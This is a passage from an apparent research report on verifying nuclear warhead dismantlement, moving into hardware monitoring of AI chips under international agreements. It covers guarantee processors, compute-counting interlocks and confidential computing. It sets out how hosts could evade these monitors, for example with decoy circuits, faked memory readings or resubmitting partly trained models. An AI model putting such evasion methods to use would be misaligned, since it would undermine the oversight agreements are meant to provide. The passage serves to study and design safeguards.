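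*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys protections from design through manufacturing and concludes that no single technique is sufficient. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips whose corruption would do the most damage, and verification by neutral third parties. A device for verifying warheads should qualify for the strictest checks, and it needs so few chips that those checks might be affordable.

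Neutrality is important because governments usually run trusted-supplier programmes for their own use. CSIS's *Trusted Chips* describes an American defence programme that had accredited 82 suppliers by early 2024, including 16 that offered chip manufacturing. A Russian inspector would have little reason to accept a chip just because the US Department of Defense had approved its maker.

### Chips with public designs

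Smaller features are harder to inspect, so both sides have good reason to choose a chip made with an old manufacturing process. The MOS 6502 is an extreme example, but outsiders had to reconstruct its circuitry. A newer alternative is a chip whose designers publish everything from the start.

The main obstacle to publishing a complete chip design has been the process design kit, the set of rules and ready-made cells that a factory gives to chip designers, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Hardware designer Andrew Huang's blog, Bunnie Studios, describes a partnership between Google and eFabless that opened such kits for processes of 90 to 180 nanometres. Designers could then publish everything down to the masks, the patterns a factory uses to print each layer of the chip.

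An open kit would also let the host and inspector in a warhead inspection look together for cells that are easily mistaken for each other, and ban them before designing anything. Dorschel and colleagues say that analysts with access to the shapes of a factory's cells can make this comparison without taking any chips apart.

Chips made with old processes have drawbacks for commercial products. Huang was advising Cramium, a start-up planning a 22-nanometre chip to store cryptographic keys and run security software. He wrote that the chips available through the open kits had too little memory for the whole application and were too slow for some newer cryptography. Cramium planned to publish the code describing the main security circuits, including a processor core based on the open RISC-V instruction set. But the factory's confidentiality rules prevented Cramium from publishing the masks, and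 the circuitry connecting the parts of the chip would be proprietary. An inspector could have studied the logic of the security circuits, but would have had no published layout to compare with microscope images.

Some readers of the post objected that a security chip should put trust before performance. One estimated that a full 180-nanometre mask set would cost less than $90,000, and that a full-sized chip would have room for far more memory than the small ones in the eFabless programme. Huang replied that hardly anyone would pay $200 for a fully checkable chip when a mostly checkable one cost $5. His reply is reasonable for consumer products but matters little for arms control, because a treaty might need only a few hundred chips and IBX II worked with a 1 MHz processor.

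Huang warns that even with an open design, someone could swap a chip at any step between the factory and the finished product, and that the eFabless chips were particularly easy to swap because they all used the same package and pin layout.

Publishing the design allows better tests of the finished chip. A tester can feed the same random data to the chip and to a simulation made from the published code, then investigate any difference. The tester can also run part of the chip faster and faster until it fails. The design shows which signal path should fail first, and added circuitry may slow a different path enough that it fails first instead. Huang acknowledges that these tests cannot guarantee that the factory added nothing, but they limit what it could add undetected.

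## Designs that need no jointly trusted processor

Even a good laboratory may be unable to prove that a modern chip has not been tampered with, so some designers have tried to do without a processor that both the host and the inspector must trust. One approach divides the information barrier into parts and lets each side supply the parts it worries about most. The other disguises the secret information before it reaches any electronics, so a compromised instrument has little to leak.

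### Dividing the barrier

TRIS kept secret and public data on separate "red" and "black" computers, but the host supplied both. Sandia's Modular ReProgrammable Information Barrier keeps the separation and changes who supplies what, as Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*. A measurement would go roughly like this:

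1. The host builds the red hardware and connects it to the detector. Since the inspector had no part in making it, the host need not fear a hidden transmitter or an extra memory chip.
2. The inspector supplies the firmware that runs on this hardware. The host checks that it can release only the agreed result. Since the host did not write it, the inspector has less reason to fear a hidden switch in the program.
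3. The host brings in the warhead. The red side processes the detector's pulses and reduces them to a result that is not secret.
4. The red side sends the result to two black units, one belonging to each party. The inspector reads it from the inspector's own unit, so the host cannot fake it with a green lamp and a battery. The host can see on its own unit what the red side has released.

The red hardware is built around an FPGA. Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications*, preferred an FPGA to a microprocessor because it has fewer unneeded functions that someone could exploit. They also wanted to use the same hardware with different sensors, so the two sides would not have to work out new checks for each instrument. But an undetected flaw in the shared hardware would affect every instrument that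 used it.

The design makes cheating harder for both sides but does not rule it out. The replay trick that could defeat IBX II would also work here. The host's red hardware could feed pulses recorded from a genuine warhead to the inspector's firmware, and both black units would show a pass. The inspector could write firmware that signals the plutonium's mass through tiny delays in the result, unless the host's hardware releases every result at a fixed time.

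Each side also has to confirm that the FPGA is running the agreed firmware. Hurd (2014) warned in a Sandia poster, *FPGA Authentication*, that testing a program once it is on an FPGA can be difficult. Both parties therefore still rely on the red chip, the host to keep it from leaking information and the inspector to run the firmware faithfully. But the inspector no longer has to trust a program and a display that the host made.

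Another Sandia project reduced the amount of secret data that the electronics keep. Padilla's *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information* describes a device that never builds a spectrum, so there is none to steal. The device adds one point to a running score for each gamma ray whose energy matches the expected isotopes, subtracts one for each that indicates an unwanted isotope, and otherwise leaves the score unchanged. Accuracy was above 80 percent with barium-133 and radium-226, and Padilla was still trying to reduce the false positives. Every pulse still passes through the electronics, however, and a rigged processor could secretly record them all.

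### Detectors that start partly full

To remove that risk, the measurement itself has to hide the secret. Cryptographers have a mathematical version of this, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for warheads.

The host shines neutrons through an item onto a set of detectors, which would normally produce a shadow picture of the item's insides. But the host has secretly exposed each detector beforehand to just enough neutrons to cancel the picture.

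Suppose there are three detectors, and each would record 1,000 counts if nothing stood in the beam:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret preload | 200 | 550 | 300 |
| Counts added through a genuine item | 800 | 450 | 700 |
| **Final count, genuine item** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Counts added through a fake | 800 | 600 | 700 |
| **Final count, fake** | **1,000** | **1,150** | **1,000** |

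The inspector sees only the final counts. For a genuine item these are all 1,000, which the inspector could have predicted before the test. The fake lets too many neutrons through the middle, and the excess of 150 is nearly five times the typical chance variation of √1,000 ≈ 32.

The chance variation in the final count must not reveal anything either. If the host preloaded the centre detector with exactly 550 counts every time, only the other 450 would vary. Over many inspections, the final count would vary by about √450 ≈ 21 instead of √1,000 ≈ 32, and the inspector could work out the 450 from that. The host avoids this by preloading with neutrons, whose number also varies by chance. The sum of the two counts then varies just as a single count averaging 1,000 would.

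Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. Their detectors were glass tubes of gel containing thousands of tiny droplets of superheated liquid, which is above its boiling point but has not boiled. A fast neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in place, so a second exposure adds to the first without any electronics. About ten minutes under pressure turns the bubbles back into droplets.

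The "warhead" was a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a hood, with seven detectors behind it. A generator produced neutrons of 14 million electronvolts (MeV). The team added up ten exposures for each pattern to reach a target of 1,191 bubbles per detector, then scored how far the seven totals differed from that target. A matching item should score about 7.

| Item under the hood | Score | Probability that chance alone would score as high |
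|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | 453 | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| One steel cube added | 133 | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The last result is the most worrying, because a host and inspector who wanted to avoid false alarms might well set a limit that let this fake through. Philippe and colleagues suggested stricter limits or repeated tests for such cases. They used only one viewing angle and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material.

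### Who checks the preload

A cheating host could preload the detectors to cancel a fake instead of a genuine warhead. To guard against this, the protocol has the host prepare ten sets of preloaded detectors for ten items, one of them the trusted reference. The inspector then randomly chooses which set goes with which item.

Suppose the other nine items are all fakes. The host's best plan is to prepare nine preloads for the fakes and one for the reference, and hope that the inspector happens to pair the reference with its own preload. That has a 1 in 10 chance. If the pairing is wrong, the host can still escape if the test misses the difference. Putting the probability of such a miss at 10 percent as well, Philippe and colleagues calculate the host's total chance of escape:

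1/10 + (9/10 × 1/10) = 0.19

Two independent rounds would reduce it to 0.19², or about 4 percent. A failed attempt may also let the inspector learn something about the real weapon, because the counts no longer cancel. This should discourage cheating, but an honest mistake with the preloads could reveal secrets too.

The random choice protects the inspector only if the reference item is present at every inspection, whereas a TRIS template needed it only once. Sandia National Laboratories (2015) reviewed the proposal and warned that needing it each time would make the reference harder to keep track of between inspections, though the reviewers liked choosing preloads and equipment at the last minute.

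Peter Marleau, a physicist at Sandia National Laboratories, raises a more basic objection in the lab's *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements*. He argues that the result is hard to trust because the inspector must stay away from the preload, the preloading and the detector. Philippe and colleagues do let the inspector take spare detectors home beforehand, and have used ones reset and exposed again afterwards to confirm that they work. Those checks would expose a faulty detector, but the inspector has to rely on the random choice to guard against a dishonest preload.

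A cheat might also choose a material that blocks fast neutrons about as well as plutonium does. Isotopes are hard to tell apart with fast neutrons, so a pit of reactor-grade plutonium might produce nearly the same image as a weapon-grade one. Testing at several neutron energies could help. Because of this weakness, a group at MIT chose a different physical effect.

### Secret foils and filters

The nuclei of each isotope absorb gamma rays at a few sharply defined energies and then re-emit them. A warhead in the path of a gamma-ray beam removes some of the rays at those energies. The MIT method sends the remaining rays into a foil containing the same isotopes, and detectors measure the rays that the foil emits. The host makes the foil and keeps its composition secret.

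In simplified form, the signal at one of these energies is:

C = F × e^(−μD)

Here D is the thickness of the isotope in the warhead, μ is how strongly the isotope absorbs at that energy, and F is what the foil would give off with nothing in the way. If the inspector measures 600 counts, the warhead might have let through 60 percent of the rays to a foil that would have given 1,000 counts, or 30 percent to a foil that would have given 2,000. Without F, the inspector cannot find D. But if the same foil stays in place while the host swaps the reference for another item, a change in C shows that the items differ.

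Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) reported the first test in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*. Depleted uranium between two layers of plastic stood in for the genuine warhead. To make the hoax warhead, the team replaced the uranium with lead sheets of almost the same mass per unit area, a swap that an ordinary X-ray picture would probably have missed.

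Two measurements of the lead hoax differed from the genuine item by 7.9 and 9.8 times the uncertainty, while a repeat measurement of the genuine item differed by 1.7. With an alarm level of 3, the method flagged the hoax both times and cleared the genuine item. The team then doubled the thickness of uranium and replaced only half of it with lead. This hoax was harder to detect but still differed by 4.6 times the uncertainty. Measuring each object took about an hour.

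Real warheads are much thicker. The team estimated that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million, with a far stronger beam and 30 detectors instead of three, could test one orientation of a uranium weapon in 15 to 20 minutes. The hardest plutonium design they considered would take about five hours.

FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes Kemp calling the method "the first unspoofable warhead verification system" when he and other MIT researchers introduced it in 2016. Vavrek and colleagues, who ran the experiments, were more careful and pointed out that the method is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the disguised spectrum and not just a yes or no. One isotope produces several peaks, each with its own version of the equation above. With enough of these equations and some reasonable guesses about the foil, an inspector might be able to solve for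 D.

Their remedy is to put extra plates of warhead material in the beam, again of secret thickness. The inspector could then work out at most the combined thickness of warhead and plates. The smooth background beneath the peaks might also contain secret information, and the team called for a thorough study of it.

### The neutron version

A related MIT method uses slow neutrons, which isotopes also absorb at characteristic energies. The neutrons start in a short pulse and the slower ones reach the detector later, so their arrival times show their energies. The host places a secret filter in the beam along with the item. Hecla and Danagoulian simulated an early version in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) and thought a measurement could take less than a second.

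Measurements took longer in the experiment, but the difference was small by arms control standards. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) reports about five minutes for each one. The researchers had no plutonium, so they used a cylinder of 90 percent molybdenum and 10 percent tungsten to imitate the proportions of plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 in a weapon. The test easily rejected cylinders with 50 and 90 percent tungsten.

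They also tried to fool it with a square block whose layers had the same thickness as the cylinder's. From the front, the beam went through identical material, so the block passed. The block failed when they turned both objects by 45 and 90 degrees, while honest copies passed at all three angles. An inspector would therefore choose angles at random, and the host would supply a new filter for each, since several views through one filter could reveal the item's shape.

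Rotation alone does not catch every fake. Two hollow spheres of different sizes but equal wall thickness would look the same from every angle, so the inspector would also have to shift the item sideways. These neutrons also barely penetrate a warhead's explosives, so the host would have to take the weapon apart first and present the bare pit. That suits a treaty on dismantling warheads better than one on counting them in storage.

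The filter gives the host a different way to cheat, because a thick enough one would block the neutrons and make every item look alike. To prevent this, Engel and Danagoulian suggest agreeing on a minimum count rate. A filter within that limit can still hide the pit's mass well. In their simulations, a filter containing 1.8 kilograms of plutonium left the inspector unable to tell whether the mass was close to zero or more than enough for a nuclear explosion.

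The 2019 experiment needed a 60 MeV electron accelerator and a flight path of 15 metres. By 2026, Kowitt and colleagues needed only a commercial neutron generator two metres from the detector. The hidden sheet of uranium has to provide the disguise, because their program-free circuit provides none. One of their two time windows covered an energy that uranium-235 absorbs strongly, and the other covered an energy that it does not. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six times the uncertainty.

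Using a ratio helps when the source is unsteady, because a weaker beam reduces both counts. But the generator's count rates varied by more than 15 percent in a single day, and the published result uses only the two days without this problem. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet repeated the rotation test with this equipment.

### Comparing two items at once

Marleau thinks the Princeton and MIT methods replace a secret in a computer with a secret in a physical object, which the inspector still cannot examine. Sandia's alternative, CONFIDANTE, has no preload or foil. It compares two items directly, using the neutrons the items themselves emit.

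The items stand on opposite sides of a detector inside a rotating mask. Wherever one half of the mask has an opening, the other half has solid plastic. Suppose each item contributes 100 counts through an opening and 20 through the plastic. As the mask turns, the detector always records 100 + 20 = 120. If the second item is a weaker fake that contributes 80 and 16, the total alternates between 100 + 16 = 116 and 20 + 80 = 100. The real mask has a complicated pattern of openings, so a difference in shape also makes the count vary.

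In *Proof of concept demonstration of CONFIDANTE*, Marleau, Krentz-Wee and Schuster (2018) tested the method on plutonium dioxide. They placed two matching hemispheres on either side of the mask and counted neutrons for 25 hours. The count varied no more than chance would explain, and an image reconstructed from the data showed only noise. They then turned one hemisphere by 90 degrees. After 15 hours, the count varied more than chance would explain, and the reconstructed image showed where the two objects differed.

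CONFIDANTE hides the host's secret only while the items match. Marleau told Sandia that slightly misaligning two genuine warheads could reveal their outlines. The two sides can reduce this risk by not recording the mask's angle, because nobody can reconstruct an image without it.

The first version recorded its data with a fast digitiser and a laptop. In the final report on COGNIZANT, the gamma-ray version of CONFIDANTE, Marleau (2025) describes replacing these with a single counter. The inspector may examine the whole instrument, test it with a known neutron source and set an upper and a lower alarm. The host then turns the mask to an angle of its choice, and the inspector starts the count. The inspector sees only whether the count has set off an alarm, not the count itself. The two sides repeat this at an agreed number of angles.

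This protects the host well, but inspectors can no longer watch the data as it comes in, which was part of CONFIDANTE's original appeal to them. With the number hidden, they again have to trust a device that turns a secret into a yes or no, although a counter with two alarms is far easier to check than a computer. A host that knows how its fake differs from the real item could also look for angles at which the difference hardly shows. Letting the inspector pick some of the angles would make that harder, but it would also reveal more about the items to the inspector.

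Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) tested the new procedure in twenty laboratory trials, described in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*. The machine moved small radiation sources in circles to imitate larger, ring-shaped ones. When the rings on the two sides differed in radius by two centimetres, the alarms went off about as often as the team had predicted with its model.

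In August 2025, Marleau's team took CONFIDANTE and COGNIZANT to Pantex, where they measured two assemblies that resemble nuclear weapons but contain no explosives. Marleau reports that both instruments could distinguish a matching pair from a mismatched one. The plan allowed the team to use two measurements of a single object as the matching case if it had no identical pair. That would be an easier test than comparing two separately made weapons with small differences.

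Two identical fakes would also match. CONFIDANTE therefore needs a genuine warhead at some point, but not necessarily at the start. If item A matches B, B matches C, and the inspector later establishes that C is genuine, then all three are genuine. Under a treaty, the two sides could begin measurements before agreeing on a reference, as long as they kept some of the measured items for later comparison.

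Vavrek and colleagues noted in 2017 that nobody had tested whether a different neutron source of the right shape and strength could fool the Sandia method. The gamma-ray version should be harder to fool because it separately checks energies typical of plutonium and of uranium.

### Templates on punched cards

When the two sides cannot keep a genuine warhead available, they need a stored template. Glaser and colleagues propose punching it into a card, using a format for IBX II, whose template is a list of twelve counts.

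The card holds 512 bits, each a hole or no hole. The counts take 24 bits each, 288 in all. The host fills another 208 bits with anything it likes, and the last 16 are a checksum that catches reading errors.

The host makes the card in private from measurements of its own warhead. The device then reads the card in front of the inspector and displays a hash commitment, a short digital fingerprint that binds the host to the data without revealing them. Next, the device measures a trusted reference item. If the item matches, the inspector accepts the card and writes down the fingerprint. The device must display the same fingerprint at later inspections, so the host can keep the card but can't alter it unnoticed.

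The 208 filler bits prevent an inspector from finding the template by guessing. An inspector who knew roughly what a warhead's spectrum looks like could otherwise calculate the fingerprints of many likely templates until one matched, but the filler bits give each guess 2²⁰⁸ possible fingerprints.

A card also lets the host reveal part of a template without revealing the rest. The host lays a mask over the card, with windows above the bits it is willing to show. In the template of Princeton's plutonium ball, the last count is 333, which in 24-bit binary is:

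000000000000000101001101

If the mask uncovers the first twelve bits, the inspector sees twelve zeros and learns only that the count is below 2¹², or 4,096. Another mask could uncover all of bin 11, which contains the thorium peak that the device uses to calibrate itself. Because both sides know roughly how many counts the thorium should add, the inspector could tell whether a hidden radiation source had upset the calibration.

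If relations improve, the host can uncover more of the card without changing the template or its fingerprint. Glaser and colleagues point out that if the host revealed the whole card, the two sides would no longer need an information barrier.

Punched cards solve the storage problem, but they do not remove the need for a jointly trusted processor. IBX II still reads the card, calculates the fingerprint and compares the spectra. A rigged device could display the old fingerprint for any card and then light the green lamp.

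### The electronics that remain

The other physical methods also use electronics, but a rigged instrument could do less harm. In the Princeton experiment, a camera and commercial software counted the bubbles. Since the final count for a genuine item is no secret, either side can photograph the tubes and count the bubbles itself. Philippe and colleagues checked the software by counting bubbles on large prints. Both sides would also monitor the neutron beam with their own equipment, so neither would have to trust the other's measurements.

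Because the MIT methods disguise the data before the detector records them, the host may not need to supply the detector or keep it afterwards. Engel and Danagoulian suggest that the inspector bring n identical sets of instruments. The host takes apart all but two, and the two sides use the remaining pair interchangeably. If the inspector has rigged two sets, the chance that the host leaves exactly those two is:

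2 / [n(n − 1)]

With ten sets, this is 2/90, or about 2 percent. The host never handles the surviving pair in private, so it has no chance to add a hidden switch. This eases the old conflict over who handles the device last. Some proposals for monitoring AI data centres likewise use devices that only their owner has to trust.

An inspector's instrument still poses a risk to the host. A warhead gives off its own radiation in all directions, so a second detector hidden in the instrument's casing could record it without any foil or filter in the way. In the 2017 experiment, thick lead blocked radiation travelling directly from the test object to the detectors. The host would need to supply or at least check that shielding, and make sure that no other part of the instrument could detect radiation.

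If the host controls the accelerator that supplies the beam, it might adjust the beam between the reference and a fake so that the two readings agree. Separate beam monitors make this harder, as does comparing counts at two energies, because a change in overall beam strength affects both. CONFIDANTE avoids the problem because it has no beam source, but its count rates are low as a result. The target for the gamma-ray version was a measurement of an hour or less, compared with 25 hours for the first matching pair.

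## Whether monitoring built into AI chips can be audited by both sides

An AI agreement would give inspectors much the same problem as a warhead treaty, with a data centre in place of the sealed container. (AI papers usually call the host the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier".) Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, assume that the host would declare how it used its AI chips. The inspector would then have to confirm that:

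- the host trained its models and produced their outputs in the way it declared;
- the declared models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires;
- the host's known data centres did no other large-scale AI work;
- the host has no hidden data centres.

A rule might cap the computing used to train a single model. Another might bar the host from deploying a model widely until it has been tested for whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that occupy thousands of AI chips for months, which excludes smaller users.

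To confirm these things, the inspector needs information about the host's models, data and code, all of which the host wants to keep secret. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying to train it. In this respect the host has more to lose than a nuclear-armed state does, because stolen weights are ready to use, while someone who learns a warhead's design still has to build the warhead.

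A warhead emits gamma rays whatever its owner declares, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors visiting a data centre would find no physical traces to distinguish permitted from prohibited computing. Monitoring equipment therefore has to observe the computing as it happens or keep trustworthy records of it.

### The gap in scale

The 6502 processor in Princeton's IBX II has 4,237 transistors. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that newer models have since surpassed, has 80 billion (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), about 19 million times as many. Someone who checked one 6502-sized circuit every minute, without a break, would need about 36 years to check one H100.

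The difference in data is nearly as large. IBX II expects about 2,000 gamma rays a second from a warhead and stores one byte for each, which comes to 16,000 bits a second. A single 100-gigabit network link carries:

100,000,000,000 / 16,000 ≈ 6 million times as much

Data moves even faster between an AI chip and its memory, at about 3 terabytes a second in the H100. At that rate, the data from a complete IBX II measurement would pass in less than a ten-millionth of a second, before a 1 MHz processor could finish one step.

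AI rules will also change, whereas a warhead test can stay fixed for decades because plutonium always emits the same gamma rays. Ansari notes that the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a limit set at today's largest training run would be a sixteenth of the largest run two years later. Developers can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a limit on training does not count. Kowitt and colleagues could build a warhead instrument with no program, but equipment for monitoring AI will occasionally need new software.

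### A second processor in the same sealed box

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposal for equipment that could cope with these conditions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) credits the original concept to David Dalrymple, one of its co-authors. The paper is one of three reports commissioned by the British research funder ARIA.

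Each AI chip, or group of chips, would share a sealed enclosure with a smaller "guarantee processor". This processor would examine the data going to and from the AI chip, check the work against agreed rules and issue a signed statement of the result. It would act as an information barrier for computing: it might certify that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations without revealing the exact number. It could also stop the AI chip from running if the work broke a rule, although an agreement could use flexHEG for verification alone.

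Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list the data the guarantee processor could use: the AI chip's memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters and power use. They favour an "interlock", a component on the only path by which data can enter or leave the chip. The interlock could treat the chip as a black box, so the interlock's designers would need to know less about the chip's internal workings.

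The most promising place Petrie and Aarne found for the interlock is the network interface controller, which connects an AI chip to the wider network. Data centre operators can already replace this controller with another company's version. The interlock would also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips could read it. They estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic there would take computing equal to about 0.5 percent of the chip's capacity, compared with 11 percent for encrypting its memory traffic.

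### Counting the operations behind a model

Petrie and Aarne work through an example in which many chips train one model and the inspector wants to know how many arithmetic operations went into it. Simple addition can count the same work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its own result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000 between them. The interlocks avoid this by keeping a separate count for each chip:

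1. The chips restart, which clears their memory. Each interlock generates a new identity number and sets its count to zero.
2. As an AI chip works, its interlock updates that chip's count.
3. When an interlock sends data, it attaches its whole list of counts.
4. The receiving interlock compares this list with its own and keeps the higher number for each chip.
5. The sum of the list is the most work that could have contributed to the data.

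For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is little beside the gigabytes that AI chips normally exchange.

A host could try to evade the limit by stopping just below it, saving the half-trained model and later feeding it back in as ordinary training data. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect outside data and sign a digital fingerprint of it, or the interlock could accept only data whose fingerprint was several months old. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait, Petrie and Aarne estimate that a host would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷.

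The second step is the weak point because the scheme assumes that each interlock has an accurate count of the work its own AI chip has done. If that count comes from the AI chip's performance counters, the inspector is relying on circuits that nobody outside the manufacturer can examine. The American NG-AMS had the same weakness, because its simple barrier chip depended on data from a Windows computer.

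Petrie and Aarne suggest having the guarantee processor redo some of the work. The host declares each operation, and the guarantee processor recalculates a random part of the result. If 1 percent of the results were false and the processor checked 500 at random, the chance of missing every false one would be:

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7 percent

This should catch false results, but a correct result doesn't prove that the AI chip did nothing else in the meantime. The guarantee processor also has to read the results from the AI chip's memory, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated host might fake those readings as they pass through other components.

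### The enclosure

The enclosure is supposed to prevent the host from separating the two processors or extracting the secret key that signs the statements. If the agreement only requires verification, the enclosure only has to show signs of tampering, so seals and cameras might be enough as long as inspectors can visit. If flexHEG also enforces the rules, the enclosure has to disable the AI chip before an intruder gets through. A fine conductive mesh in the walls could detect a break. The enclosure could then disable the chip with a burst of high voltage, permanent changes to tiny fuses throughout the chip, or nanothermite, which burns hot enough to destroy the chip.

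Sealed boxes are hard to use in a data centre. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the box's walls. The chips also break down often. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, with confirmed hardware problems causing 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions. If technicians cannot open the box, the operator has to put spare chips inside or run without the ones that fail.

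The best commercial enclosures protect small security processors. In April 2025 only four devices held the highest rating under the relevant American standard, and their makers published little about how they worked. This secrecy may help against thieves, but a host and an inspector would both want to see the design. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably break into even the best current enclosures, though they cannot say what each break-in would cost.

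### Who approves the updates

Whoever controls the guarantee processor's software controls what it reports, so Petrie and Aarne propose that it accept an update only if enough of the agreed parties have signed it. If three governments hold signing keys and any two can approve an update, two of them can impose a rule on the third. Requiring all three signatures prevents this, but it also lets any one government block an urgent security repair.

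The host could also ignore an update it disliked. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could require a fresh licence every three months and block the AI chip without one. But the parties that issue licences could then shut down the host's data centres by withholding them. Petrie and Aarne consider a basic set of rules that nobody could revoke, under which the chips would always run at reduced speed. However, nobody could repair a security flaw in those rules without the users' cooperation.

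Updates also add auditing work. An inspector can read IBX II's 4,000-byte program once and then check that it has not changed. If flexHEG were updated every three months, both sides would have to examine the changes each time, because any update could introduce a hidden switch.

### From a software change to a new chip

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding these functions. The quicker ones rely more heavily on hardware that neither side can fully inspect.

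| Option | What changes | Time to deploy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Programs on the ordinary processors that manage the AI chips | Fastest, but no figure given | The host can run other software instead |
| Firmware | Built-in software on existing chips | 2–4 years if integration is easy | The manufacturer has to sign it, and the chip's design stays secret |
| Retrofit | An added or replaced component, with an enclosure around it | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Easier for the host to disconnect |
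| Full integration | The AI chip or its circuit board | 3.7–7.9 years | Needs the manufacturer's help and is hard to audit |

Under the estimate for full integration, changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and the new chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in advanced AI work. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, a date only the quicker options could have met. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one retrofitted version, which they thought engineers could design and test in less than two years.

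Petrie and Aarne estimate that a major independent project would cost $10 million to $100 million. It would develop a tamper-evident enclosure, an open guarantee processor, a way to record computations, and software to check the records. Their staffing estimates for these four jobs total 52 to 92 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. They also want flexHEG not to burden AI developers significantly. Their rough guess is that a cost increase would be significant at 1 or 2 percent in typical cases, 5 percent where regulations required the equipment, and 20 percent where it had high-level support.

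### What both sides could audit

Petrie and colleagues want flexHEG to be fully open source, but this would not make the design of the AI chip beside it public. The audit would divide roughly as follows.

| Part | Could both sides audit it? |
|---|---|
| Guarantee processor's design | Yes, if its designers publish it |
| Finished guarantee processors | In part, by scanning random samples |
| Monitoring software and rules for updating it | Yes, but again after every update |
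| Enclosure | In part, by studying its design and attacking samples |
| AI chip, its memory and its firmware | No, they would have to trust the manufacturers |
| Rest of the network controller | No, unless its maker publishes the design |
| Approval of outside training data | No, they would have to trust the auditor who signed it |

The limits of chip imaging described earlier apply to scanning finished guarantee processors. Petrie and Aarne suggest two other safeguards. The first is to use an FPGA, whose regular structure may be easier to inspect, and to vary how the same logic is laid out on it so that a hidden circuit cannot target a particular arrangement. The second is to install three processors from different manufacturers and act on the answer that at least two give, so that a hidden switch in one of them would not affect the result.

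Baker and colleagues point out that if the published security circuit sits inside a closed chip, the inspector would also have to confirm that the circuit controls the rest of the chip. A host could include a perfect copy of the agreed circuit as a decoy, connected to nothing important.

### Confidential computing

Some AI chips already have security features that could do part of this job. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to look into. Cloud customers use it to keep their data from the company that owns the machines. In an inspection, it could work like this:

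1. The host and inspector agree on a test program, and both read its code.
2. The host encrypts its model and the inspector encrypts its test questions, so that only this program on approved hardware can read them.
3. The hardware runs the program and releases only the agreed result.
4. It signs the result with a secret key to confirm that the approved program produced it.

The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have used confidential computing in a pilot project to run safety tests on AI models. The method lets the host hide its model from the inspector, and the inspector hide the test questions from the host, which could otherwise use them to prepare a model to pass.

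Monitoring built into AI chips is difficult to use between rival states because both must trust the chip's maker. In Nvidia's system, the signing key comes from the factory, and anyone who obtains it can sign false results. A British agency and an American company may both be willing to trust Nvidia, but a Chinese inspector would have less reason to. An American inspector would have similar doubts about Huawei, which has also announced or built a version of confidential computing.

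Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, including several in hardware security, and reviewed the track record of hardware security features. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component with a high security rating. Intel counted 55 weaknesses discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and related functions. Chip companies have a strong incentive to put speed ahead of security. Some flaws can't be fixed once the chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

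The host controls the building, so it has physical access to the chips, which makes the problem worse. Petrie and Aarne noted that Nvidia did not claim its system could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. They also reported in April 2025 that the system did not yet protect work spread over many servers, such as large training runs, though Nvidia planned to extend it. Scher and Thiergart had already warned that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against states.

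Some of the evidence is encouraging. Baker and colleagues cite the iPhone, whose protections hobbyists used to break regularly and now rarely can. They concede that existing features might turn out to be good enough, and think security features inside the chip could give the clearest view of what it computes. But Nvidia's version, as Petrie and Aarne described it, also stopped other companies' devices from reading the AI chip's memory, so a retrofitted guarantee processor could not recalculate the results stored there unless Nvidia changed the feature.

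### Comparing a scanned chip with its design code

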